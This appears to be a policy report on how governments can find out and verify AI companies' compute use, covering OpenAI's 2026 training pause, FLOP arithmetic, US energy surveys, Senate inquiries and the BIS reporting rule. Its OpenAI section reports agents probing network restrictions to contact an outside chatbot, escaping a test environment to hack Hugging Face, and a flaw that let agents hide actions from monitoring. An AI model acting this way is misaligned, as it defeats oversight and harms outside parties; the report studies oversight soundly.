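# How governments can find out and check how AI companies use computing power

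## What governments want to know about AI computing power, and what it takes to check an answer

Compute is the computing power that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Training is the computation that produces or changes a model, and inference is running a finished model, either for customers or inside the company. Governments that want to follow frontier AI, the most advanced systems, ask how much compute a company has and how it uses it. They can use the answers to estimate roughly what the company can build and how soon. Usually an official asks in writing, the company answers in writing, and the official cannot test the answer.

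### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said it had paused training and tool use for its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* describes the incident on 20 September that prompted the pause. An AI agent (a model that uses tools and works through a task in many steps) had to find obscure information without internet access. It probed its network restrictions until it reached an outside chatbot, tested it with a simple question and then sent it 18 requests for help with the task. OpenAI's automatic cut-off did not activate, and staff stopped the test manually two and a half hours after an alert.

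OpenAI stopped the affected training run. It then decided to pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models until it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had done more red-teaming (attacking its own defences to find weaknesses).

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but said so only on 23 October, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The coverage mentions no earlier announcement. If there was none, outsiders had reason to believe for 22 days that training was still paused. The length of the pause is also unclear. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed 11 days after the pause began, which would put the start on 20 September, the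 day of the incident. But OpenAI also says it decided to pause everything else after it had stopped the one affected run, so the wider pause may have been shorter than 11 days.

No outside body appears to have confirmed that the pause took place. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, came closest. On 22 October they reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. Their review concerned the security of the systems, so even a full check of the patches would not have shown whether training had stopped.

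On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, the assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), depending on the assessment, and Apollo will have six people working within the company for four months. Thezvi welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, is more critical. Its article *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual researchers and choose which staff they speak to, and can withhold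 information from Apollo on grounds of security or intellectual property.

The assessments are also limited for an official interested in compute. OpenAI says the first ones focus on safeguards and on alignment, which is roughly whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. An assessor with good access to a training run can learn a great deal about that run, but won't learn from it about other runs that nobody has mentioned.

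OpenAI also claimed to have paused only part of its work. It had announced an earlier pause in August, after its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this one covered only some aspects of training, and that smaller-scale training and evaluation continued while the largest planned runs stayed on hold. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing our model development* that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

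The September wording is broader but no clearer. It is unclear which models count as the most capable, and whether "with tool-use" limits only the inference or also the training and evaluation. When describing the restart, OpenAI mentioned internal inference and reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and whatever earned a good score is strengthened. It did not mention serving customers or pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Its chips may therefore have been busy throughout, and even if the announcement was entirely true, someone reading the electricity meter outside could have seen no change.

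Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the company's caution a good decision in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She added that all the leading developers are in a race, and that the open question is whether the public can trust them to weigh the risks properly with a competitor close behind. A rival firm deciding whether to slow down too, or a government deciding whether to step in, needs firmer evidence than a company's statement.

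### Why officials look at chips

A developer needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people to make a model. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is the easiest of these for governments to control. Anyone who has a dataset or a published algorithm can copy it at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object in a particular place, and nobody else can use its capacity while one company is using it.

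Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues describe AI supercomputers of early 2024 as tens of thousands of chips drawing up to dozens of megawatts, in buildings as large as several football fields, and the largest sites have since exceeded those figures. Their builders need permits, a power allocation and heavy cooling equipment. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres with a power capacity above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. A small government office could go through that many one by one.

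Compute can also be measured. An inspector can count chips, and each type has a measurable speed, memory and rate of communication with neighbouring chips. Talent has no comparable measures, and the nearest are things like citation counts.

Only a few companies supply the most advanced AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of them, and it depends on extreme ultraviolet machines for printing circuits that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the kind that most AI developers use. The shares will have shifted since, but a government that wants to know where the chips went can still start with a short list of sellers.

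The same paper lists several weaknesses of compute as a guide to what a company can do. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips. A narrow model, such as one built for a military purpose, may be dangerous after little training. An operator, the company that controls the chips, might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, although nobody has yet shown this for an AI supercomputer. Training might also one day spread across many small sites. Most important for the OpenAI case, finding a data centre does not reveal which models are in it. For that, the owner has to record and report how its computers are used, which raises privacy problems when customers share the machines.

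Sastry and colleagues also write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". That is about right for the hardware. But they distinguish what a cluster of chips could compute from what a particular model used in training, and they concede that measures of the latter are not fully standardised. An official who has counted the chips knows the most they could have computed, but has to investigate separately how they were used, with weaker evidence.

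### The arithmetic of an example site

To see what a chip count can reveal, suppose that a data centre holds 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers as a computer represents them. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, runs at roughly this speed in a number format common in training. Together the chips could perform 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

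No training run gets that much out of them. Chips wait for data from memory and from one another, so a run turns only part of the theoretical speed into useful work. This part is the utilisation. At 40 percent the site delivers 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so a run that takes the whole site for 90 days comes to:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

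The same sum works in chip-days, where one chip-day is one chip available for one day. The run takes 9 million of them, and each yields about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. With that figure an official can put a size on any slice of the site's time:

| Chips in use | Days | Chip-days | Total FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90 | 9,000,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | 11 | 1,100,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
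| 30,000 | 11 | 330,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 | 90 | 900,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |

American rules use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for training a single model, and European rules use 10²⁵. The whole site would pass the European threshold in about three days and the American one in about 29. A tenth of the site would take about 29 days to pass the European threshold and 289 to pass the American one.

Two of the inputs, utilisation and chip speed, are uncertain. The 90-day run comes to 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30 percent utilisation and 3.9 × 10²⁶ at 50 percent, and only the operator knows the true value. A chip can be busy every second of the day and still reach only 40 percent utilisation. Chip speed depends on the number format. Many chips work about twice as fast when each number takes up half as many bits, and developers increasingly train with shorter numbers, so a company that reports a FLOP total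 should say which format it used.

A site's power draw gives a rough check on the number of chips its operator declares. Sastry and colleagues use a figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a unit of eight H100 chips. The example site would hold 12,500 such units and draw about 128 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. If an operator declared 50,000 chips of this type but drew enough power for 100,000, a government would have reason to ask for an explanation.

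### Four questions an official may ask

*How much compute exists?* The example site has 100,000 chips of a stated type. The type matters as much as the number, because a newer chip may do several times as much work. This is the easiest of the four questions to check from outside, because chips leave evidence in sales, buildings and power connections. The answer also changes slowly, since a site does not double in size in a week.

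*Who controls it?* Anyone using AI chips must either own them or rent time on them, and renting from a cloud provider is more common, so the owner of a data center may not be the one using its chips. One company might own the example site and rent 70,000 chips to one developer and 30,000 to another, and satellite images wouldn't show who rents them. Each developer decides what to run on the chips it rents, though the owner can normally cut off its access. To find a developer's total, an official has to add the chips it owns to those it rents from every provider, without double-counting chips that both the owner and the developer report.

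*How is a company's computing power divided between training, internal research and customers?* The answer shows whether the company mostly uses it to sell access to existing models or to develop new ones. Sastry and colleagues cite figures from Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business that put inference, the running of trained models, at 80 to 90 percent and 90 percent of the workload, respectively. These figures are of little help because they date from 2021 or earlier and describe machine learning in general, so a frontier developer's share may be quite different.

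The categories are also hard to define. During reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at its tasks, and each attempt involves the same kind of computation as answering a customer. One company may count those chip-days as training and another as inference, both in good faith. Internal research is also hard to classify, because it includes small training runs, tests of finished models and agents that write code for the staff. If officials ask for percentages without defining the categories, they will get numbers they cannot compare across companies.

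*Is a given run under way?* This was the question in September. It concerns one activity on some of the chips over a few days, and the answer is soon out of date. An official who had written to OpenAI on 25 September with a two-week deadline would have received the reply on 9 October, eight days after training resumed. Total activity is also a poor guide. If the example site had given 30,000 chips to the paused work and switched them off, its power draw would have dropped by somewhat less than a third. It would have stayed about the same if the operator had moved customers onto those chips or secretly continued the run.

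### From disclosure to verification

Governments can get answers to these questions on very different terms, and people often use the names for those terms loosely.

Disclosure is information that a company chooses to release, at a time it chooses. OpenAI's September announcement and its October announcement of the restart are both examples. Even when disclosure is detailed and honest, the company decides which details to include.

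Under mandatory reporting, the law sets the question, the deadline and the penalty for a false answer. One policy that Sastry and colleagues examine would require cloud providers and AI developers to report the compute they use for training. Officials would then get comparable answers from everyone the rule covers, but the information would still come from the companies themselves.

Monitoring gives the official a continuous stream of observations, including of what happens between requests for information. For instance, a meter could send the example site's power readings to a regulator every minute, and more refined meters might distinguish training from inference. The value of the readings depends on who controls the meter. If the operator installs and maintains it and forwards the readings, the regulator is in effect still relying on the operator's own reports.

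Verification means testing a claim against evidence that the party making the claim cannot freely alter. The verifier is a government office or someone acting for it. Suppose the operator of the example site declares that it performed no reinforcement learning on a named model between two dates, and hands over a record of what every chip did instead. The verifier could compare the number of chips in the record with the manufacturer's sales figures, and could re-run a random sample of the recorded work to see whether it gives the recorded result. On a smaller scale, OpenAI disclosed the patches to METR and Redwood, but to verify them, the two organisations would have had to try the old attacks again and confirm that they failed.

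Verifying that a run did not happen is much harder than verifying that it did, because the verifier must account for all the chips that could have hosted it, rather than check good records of a single run. The verifier can still estimate how much computing remains unexplained. If the operator can explain 99 percent of the example site's time over 11 days, the unexplained part is 11,000 chip-days, or about 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is far too little for a large run, though it could cover a modest amount of further training on an existing model. If the operator can explain only 70 percent, the unexplained part is more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Neither figure includes undeclared compute, meaning chips or whole data centres that the verifier does not know about.

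Honest operators can also be wrong about their own systems. OpenAI's cut-off failed on 20 September, and METR and Redwood found a way for agents to escape its monitoring, so a company's internal log needs testing even when nobody suspects the company of lying. Testing takes time and skill. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers had two days on site at first, and six in total, after the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

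## Letters from legislators and a survey of data-centre energy use in the United States

Legislators who want to know how companies use their computers usually begin with a letter. In March 2026, two US senators sent one about data centres' electricity use. Eight months later, the government proposed a national survey, which no company has yet had to complete. Data centres need electricity to run chips, so their electricity use is an indirect measure of computing power.

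### The letter and the reply

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote on 25 March to Tristan Abbey, the head of the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026). They urged him to make data centres and other large electricity users report every year on their hourly, annual and peak consumption, the prices they pay, the cost of the grid upgrades their sites require, and how the energy used by AI servers compares with that used by general cloud computing. They also reminded him that a 1974 law lets EIA demand data from any facility engaged in "major energy consumption", and asked for answers by 9 April.

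Abbey replied that day. In the reply, EIA (2026) told the senators that it was running three pilot studies, would follow them with a second set in at least three more states, and expected to finish both sets by 30 September. It planned to develop a mandatory survey after that.

In a press release of 15 April, *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren's office credited the plan for a mandatory survey to the senators' request. But Abbey had talked publicly about collecting data on data centres in December 2025, and the senators opened their letter by supporting his "reported plans". On 24 March, a day before the date on the letter, he told Reuters that the pilots would start the next day and would eventually lead to "a mainstay-type survey" (*US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*). The senators published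 their letter on 26 March, after the pilots had started.

The letter did not cause the pilots, but it may have led Abbey to commit in writing to a mandatory survey and to an end date for the pilots. Warren's office says this was the first time EIA had announced such a plan.

Abbey left several of the senators' questions unanswered. He did not say whether EIA would publish figures on data centres' power consumption, and he did not mention hourly demand, electricity prices or how AI servers compare with other machines. The senators had few ways to get answers other than writing again.

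### What the pilots asked

In its launch announcement, EIA (2026) said it had identified 196 companies that operate data centres in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It asked each company to report on at least one site in its region. Companies in Texas and Washington state received a web questionnaire, and EIA planned to interview those in the Northern Virginia and DC area in person.

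The questions covered a data centre's type, floor area, year of construction, energy sources, annual electricity consumption, cooling and servers. EIA also asked about on-site generation and power usage effectiveness, which is a site's total electricity divided by the part that reaches the computing equipment. To save companies time, EIA gave each one only some of the questions.

Companies could decline to answer because EIA ran the pilots under a standing approval for small tests, which permits only voluntary questions. A company with ten sites in Texas could report on only one, so the design suits a test of the questionnaire but cannot produce a total for the state. Abbey told the senators that the results would not count as official statistics. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) mentions no published results by late November, and it is unclear how many of the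 196 companies replied or whether the second set of pilots ran on time.

EIA had some reason to go slowly. In 2024 it used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners, whose data centres also use a lot of power. Two mining companies sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive, and the survey stopped. EIA had also tried a data-centre pilot in the 2018 edition of its survey of commercial buildings, and published the results in *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021).

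### What the Paperwork Reduction Act requires

The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 protects people and companies from needless government forms. Before a federal agency puts the same questions to ten or more of them, it normally needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the president's staff. The agency has to do the following:

1. It drafts the form, estimates how long people will take to fill it in, and publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The public then has 60 days to comment.
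2. It considers the comments, revises the form if necessary and sends it to OMB. It also publishes a second notice, which gives the public 30 days to comment to OMB.
3. It waits for OMB, which has up to 60 days after receiving the form to approve it, require changes or refuse. OMB must leave the 30 days for comment before it decides. An approved form gets a control number, valid for up to three years, and without a valid number the agency cannot penalise anyone for failing to answer.

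The legal minimum is therefore about three months, plus the time the agency spends on drafting and on reading comments. EIA's new annual survey of energy use in manufacturing is a typical example. PolicyRisk's *Agency Information Collection Extension With Changes* (2026) dates the first notice to 9 February 2026, with comments open until 10 April. EIA (2026) published the second notice on 5 May, and its 30-day comment period ended on 4 June.

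The data-centre survey reached the first of these steps on 27 November. Voltgrid News reports that it would cover every American data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, and that EIA expects 1,400 respondents to file once a year. If EIA and OMB move as they did on the manufacturing survey, the dates come out roughly like this:

| Date | Event | Days since the letter |
|---|---|---|
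| 25 March 2026 | Senators' letter; pilots begin | 0 |
| 9 April 2026 | EIA's reply | 15 |
| 30 September 2026 | Planned end of the pilots | 189 |
| 27 November 2026 | First notice of the survey | 247 |
| 26 January 2027 | First comment period closes | 307 |
| Late March 2027 (estimate) | Second comment period closes | about 360 |
| Late April 2027 (estimate) | OMB's time to decide runs out | about 390 |

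Companies can only start filling in the form after that. EIA says it will run the survey in 2027, and the first answers will cover 2026. Because EIA must then collect and check the answers, the totals are unlikely to appear before the second half of 2027.

EIA did not list the questions in the notice or state whether companies would have to answer them, although Abbey had written in April of a mandatory survey. It estimates that the survey will take respondents 12,200 hours in total, or about 8.7 hours each. A company could report a few annual totals for a site in that time, but hardly a detailed history of what its servers did.

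The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, an infrastructure permitting bill, would direct EIA to measure data centres' electricity use. According to an unconfirmed report by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), Congress passed the bill on 1 December.

### What a year's electricity use reveals about compute

Nobody in the federal government measures how much electricity data centres use. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory produces the main national estimates. The latest edition of its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) starts from shipments of equipment and models how much power each device and its cooling will need. It projects that data centres will use 11.8 percent of American electricity in 2030, with scenarios ranging from 9.5 to 15.3 percent.

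Estimates of past consumption are also rough. A Harvard-led team studied 403 hyperscale sites, the very large ones that serve cloud and internet companies. The team multiplied each site's capacity by the hours in a year and by the share of capacity it assumed the site used, according to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity*. That gave 82 terawatt-hours a year, within a range that TechRadar's *So much for green AI* puts at 68 to 99. The difference between 68 and 99 would power more than 20 sites like the 100,000-chip one in the previous section.

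The same study attributes about 15 percent of Virginia's electricity sales to the data centres it covered. Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity seller, estimates that data centres bought 28 percent of what its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. Aldern cites both figures in *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* and notes that no federal system exists to check them. The two figures cover different sites and sellers, so they need not agree. A survey of individual sites would help to explain such gaps.

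A site's annual energy consumption is useful mainly because it limits how much computing the site could have done. Dividing it by the hours in the year gives the site's average power, and dividing that by the power usage effectiveness gives the average power of the computing equipment. An official who knows the type of chip can use this figure to set a rough limit on how many ran at once. Repeating the survey every year would also show how fast total consumption is growing.

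The 1-megawatt threshold looks low enough for this purpose. A site of that size can power fewer than 800 H100 chips, which at 40 percent utilisation would need about a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold for a single model. Newer chips would be faster, but a frontier developer would still need many such sites. EIA may not have a complete list of sites, however. TechRadar cites general estimates of about 5,000 data centres in the country, while EIA has 1,400 respondents. Many of the 5,000 may be smaller than 1 megawatt, though, and one respondent may run several sites.

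An annual total of energy use cannot show when the chips were busy. The example site's chips and the servers around them draw about 128 megawatts at full load, or roughly 1,120 gigawatt-hours over a year. If the operator had switched off 30,000 of the chips for 11 days, the length OpenAI gave for its pause in September, it would have saved about 10 gigawatt-hours, less than 1 percent of the annual total. A cool summer might change the energy used for cooling by as much.

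A site's annual electricity use also can't show what its chips were used for. If the operator used the whole site for 29 days to train a model past the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the site's electricity use for the year could be nearly the same as if it had served customers throughout. Separate figures for AI servers, which the senators asked for, would at least exclude ordinary web hosting and storage, but they would still combine training and inference.

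The survey would also cover buildings rather than AI developers, and a landlord that reports a building's electricity use would not have to report what each tenant uses the electricity for.

Even if EIA collected all this, other officials would not see the data for individual sites. The senators had recommended that EIA make the information public, but it plans to publish only aggregates, under a 2018 confidentiality law that restricts such data to statistical purposes. A ministry or regulator that wanted to know how much compute one company controls would get only a national total, which would not show that company's share separately.

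### The Senate inquiries of 2026

Other senators wrote to the companies directly. *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech's Case for AI Data Centers* (Popli, 2026), published in October, describes an inquiry by Warren and two fellow Democrats, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal. Their offices spent a year examining Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, the chip-rental company CoreWeave, and Digital Realty and Equinix, which lease out data-centre space. This appears to be the investigation into electricity costs that Warren opened in December 2025.

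The offices requested information from the companies and interviewed employees, according to UA.News' *US Senate questions benefits of AI data centers*. They wanted to know, among other things, how many permanent jobs the sites create, who pays for new power plants and power lines, and what agreements the companies make with local authorities. The article gives no deadline for the replies.

Several companies declined to give full figures on permanent staff. Others gave a ratio of about one permanent employee per megawatt. At that rate, the example site would employ somewhat more than 100 people. None of the seven companies accepted the principle that it should pay for energy infrastructure needed only for its data centres.

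The senators found that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft regularly sought nondisclosure agreements for their projects. The inquiry brought some change, as Microsoft said it would stop requiring local authorities to sign them and Amazon made a similar promise. Google and Meta made no such commitment.

The companies withheld a headcount, which is much less commercially sensitive than a list of chips or a schedule of training runs. A senator who asked how many chips were training an unreleased model would probably learn less than these three did about jobs.

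In a separate inquiry, announced in EIN Presswire's *Whitehouse, Heinrich, and Van Hollen Probe AI Companies*, three Democratic senators wrote to eight companies, including Meta, OpenAI and xAI, about twelve planned data centres that would run on new gas plants. They asked why the companies had chosen gas, whether they would capture the carbon dioxide and what return they expected, with answers due by 27 March 2026. The size of a dedicated gas plant gives some indication of how much compute a company intends to install. But the listed questions don't cover the chips or their purpose, so an official would still have to work those out even if the companies answered in full.

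### Why letters are slow and hard to check

A company has no legal duty to answer a senator's letter. A Senate committee can issue a subpoena, but normally only with the support of its chair or a majority, and the senators behind both of these inquiries were in the minority party. In October 2025, 20 House Democrats wrote to the Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group, about how to divide the cost of power. Thirteen months later, Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026) still listed as an open question whether the group had answered them on separate electricity rates for data centres.

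Regulators have more power to get answers than legislators who write letters. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, can order companies to answer questions and hand over documents, and can go to court if they refuse. On 30 September 2026 Reuters reported that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC would still have to check whether the information the companies gave it was accurate, and it usually keeps such material confidential.

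Texas got many more answers than the senators did, but the public can read few of them. After a directive from the governor, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, sent data-centre developers more than 250 questions and received responses for 95 percent of the projects. ERCOT then asked the developers of more than 400 projects whether it could publish their individual figures on energy, water, noise and location. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that by 3 December the developers of only six projects had indicated that they were open to this. Developers may have answered the original questions partly because they need ERCOT's cooperation to connect to the grid, and partly because ERCOT had promised to keep individual answers confidential.

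Whoever writes the letter also has to know in advance what to ask, and it takes considerable expertise to write questions that a company cannot answer selectively. The senators wanted EIA to compare AI servers with general cloud computing, but did not define an AI server. One company might count every machine with a graphics chip, even those that render films, while another might count only the machines that train or run large language models. An official could clear this up in a minute of conversation, but doing it in writing would take another exchange of letters, and even EIA's prompt reply took 15 days.

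The hardest problem is getting evidence to check companies' answers. A senator's office has no meter at the site and no right to see the company's records, so it can only compare the reply with other replies and with public documents. EIA is in a somewhat better position because electricity suppliers already report their sales to it, but they report by broad class of customer, such as residential or industrial, so EIA cannot separate out a data centre's consumption. According to 商傳媒, the infrastructure bill would change the suppliers' reporting form to include computing sites, and the federal energy regulator has approved a proposal that utilities report customers using 50 megawatts or more to a register of large loads. EIA could then compare the consumption a data centre reports with its supplier's bill, except for any power that the site generates itself.

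### What letters are good for

Letters take little staff time. The senators' letter was four pages long, whereas EIA estimates that its survey will cost respondents about $1.16 million a year in staff time. Any legislator can send a letter the same day, without a new law or anyone's approval. Letters suit questions with answers that change slowly and that the recipient has little reason to hide, such as the start date of an agency's survey.

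When legislators' letters are public, they also help outsiders hold the recipient to its answer. Anyone can now compare Abbey's commitment to a mandatory survey with the November notice, in which EIA did not say that companies must respond, and ask about the difference before comments close on 26 January.

A refusal to answer can also be useful, because it gives legislators a reason to make answering compulsory. Congress was already considering compulsory reporting of environmental data. A 2024 bill on the environmental effects of AI would have set up a voluntary reporting system. The 2026 version would require every AI data centre above 50 megawatts to report each year to the Environmental Protection Agency, which could fine an operator whose report was more than six months late, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*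 (2026). The bill does not set the amount of the fine or give the agency extra money to check the reports.

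## Mandatory reports on training runs and computing clusters in the United States

The federal government has tried once to make AI companies report their compute directly, rather than the electricity it consumes. The attempt lasted less than 15 months and led to a proposed rule and a single survey, whose answers are confidential. Several states have since passed laws on the most advanced models, and a similar bill is before Congress, but neither the laws nor the bill seems to require companies to report how they divide their chips among training, research and customers.

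### Executive Order 14110 and the first survey

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a set of instructions to federal agencies on AI, on 30 October 2023. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on any "dual-use foundation model" (a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public safety) that they were developing or intended to develop. The Secretary also had to make anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster report its location and total computing power.

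A president needs a statute to compel private companies to report to the government. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information about whether American industry can support national defence. Earlier orders had delegated this power to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that also runs export controls.

BIS issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order. It moved much faster than EIA, which will need more than a year to get from the senators' letter to its first survey answers. BIS probably saved time because it had standing approval from the Office of Management and Budget for surveys of industries that matter to defence.

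The public has learned very little from the survey. The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing such answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. Eight months after the survey, BIS still put the number of companies above its reporting thresholds at "between zero and 15". It may have given a wide range to protect the companies or because it did not know the number.

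### The quarterly reports proposed in September 2024

A single survey soon goes out of date, so BIS proposed to collect reports every quarter. It published the proposal on 11 September 2024 in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). An American person or company would have had to report if it did either of these things, or planned to within six months:

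- conduct a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations;
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, whose machines are linked at more than 300 gigabits per second.

The links can be indirect, so if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster. Companies also had to leave out any speed gained from sparsity, a technique in which chips skip some of the zeros in a calculation. Manufacturers often include this gain in the speeds they advertise. BIS planned to cover models trained mainly on biological data in a separate survey, with a threshold a thousand times lower.

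Reporting would have worked as follows:

1. By 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, the company emails BIS a notification of its activities above the thresholds, including those it plans for the next six months.
2. BIS sends detailed questions, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer.
3. If the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit them. If they are complete but unclear, it has seven days to answer further questions, and can ask for longer.
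4. A company that no longer has anything to report confirms this every quarter for seven quarters, and can then stop.

The questions had to cover the company's training activities and how it protected them, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-teaming. BIS could also ask about anything else related to safety or national security.

This list did not include how a company divides its compute, or a cluster's location and total computing power, although Biden's order required companies to report the last two. BIS could have added all of these, because the list was only a minimum. But officials would have learned how many chip-days went to customers only if BIS had asked and had defined the categories.

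BIS estimated that new respondents would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, compared with 8.7 hours for each respondent to EIA's planned survey of data centres.

### What the example site would have had to report

The thresholds are easier to judge with the 100,000-chip example site used earlier, again at 40 percent utilisation:

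| Activity | Compute | Report due? |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring the site as one network | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | No, but one more chip would require it |
| The same, in a number format that doubles chip speed | 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Yes |
| Training on the whole site for 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes |
| Training on 30,000 chips for 90 days | 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No |
| Training on the whole site for 11 days | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No |
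| Serving customers from the whole site for a year | about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | No |

The example site sits exactly on the cluster threshold, so whether its owner had to report would have depended on technical choices. BIS did not specify a number format, so the owner could have avoided reporting by counting operations on 16-bit numbers, but would have had to report the same chips if counting operations on 8-bit numbers. An owner could also have linked two halls of 50,000 chips each by a slower connection and treated them as two clusters, each at half the threshold. The slower connection would make it harder to train one model across both halls but would hardly affect serving customers.

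Utilisation also affects whether a training run must be reported. The 90-day run on 30,000 chips falls just short of the reporting threshold at 40 percent utilisation, but at 50 percent it reaches 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the developer has to report it.

The cluster rule would have been more useful than the training rule for detecting hidden work, because it covered the hardware regardless of how its owner used it. If the owner reported the cluster and a customer reported a training run on it, BIS could also have compared the two reports. It is less clear whether a developer that only rents chips "possesses" a cluster, so BIS might have had to rely on the owner to report it.

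The quarterly schedule is too slow for a question like the one about OpenAI's pause. If the rule had been in force in September 2026, OpenAI's July notification would have listed the large runs it planned until mid-January. Its next notification would have been due on 15 October, two weeks after training resumed. If BIS had sent its questions that day, OpenAI could have answered as late as 14 November. OpenAI would not have had to mention the pause in its notification, because the rule covered starting and planning large runs but not stopping them.

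A developer could finish a large run before having to report it. If it decided on 16 April to train on the whole site for 90 days, the run would end around 15 July, when the notification was due. But companies usually plan runs of that size further ahead, so most would have appeared in the six-month outlook.

### BIS had no procedure for checking the answers

BIS could send back incomplete answers and ask about unclear ones, but the proposed regulation contained no procedure for checking whether answers were true.

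BIS had some legal power to inspect companies. The Federal Register notice quotes a passage of the Defense Production Act that lets the government inspect a company's "books, records, and other writings, premises or property", so BIS could have argued for sending inspectors to count the chips or read the logs. But it set out no schedule or method for inspections and did not tell companies which records of chip use to keep, so useful logs might no longer have existed by the time an inspector arrived.

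The penalties gave companies some reason to be truthful. Willfully refusing a demand under the Act can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, and knowingly lying to a federal agency is a separate crime. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the threat of prison probably worries the employee who signs the report. Neither penalty helps if the company is honestly mistaken about its own systems.

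### What became of the rule

BIS stopped taking comments on 11 October 2024 and had not issued a final rule when Donald Trump returned to office. He revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day, 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed another order directing agencies to review what they had done under the revoked one, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his AI policy.

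The quarterly reports therefore never became compulsory. BIS does not appear to have finalised the rule since, and it is unclear whether the bureau formally withdrew it. The January 2024 survey seems to be the only time the federal government has compelled AI developers as a group to report on large training runs.

A final rule would have lasted longer, because agencies normally need a new round of notice and comment to repeal one, and companies would have had to keep reporting in the meantime. The revocation came 131 days after BIS published its proposal, which is little time to finish a disputed rule.

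### What American law requires now

No federal law currently requires AI developers to report regularly on their compute. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary agreements with some of them. Three states have passed laws on frontier models.

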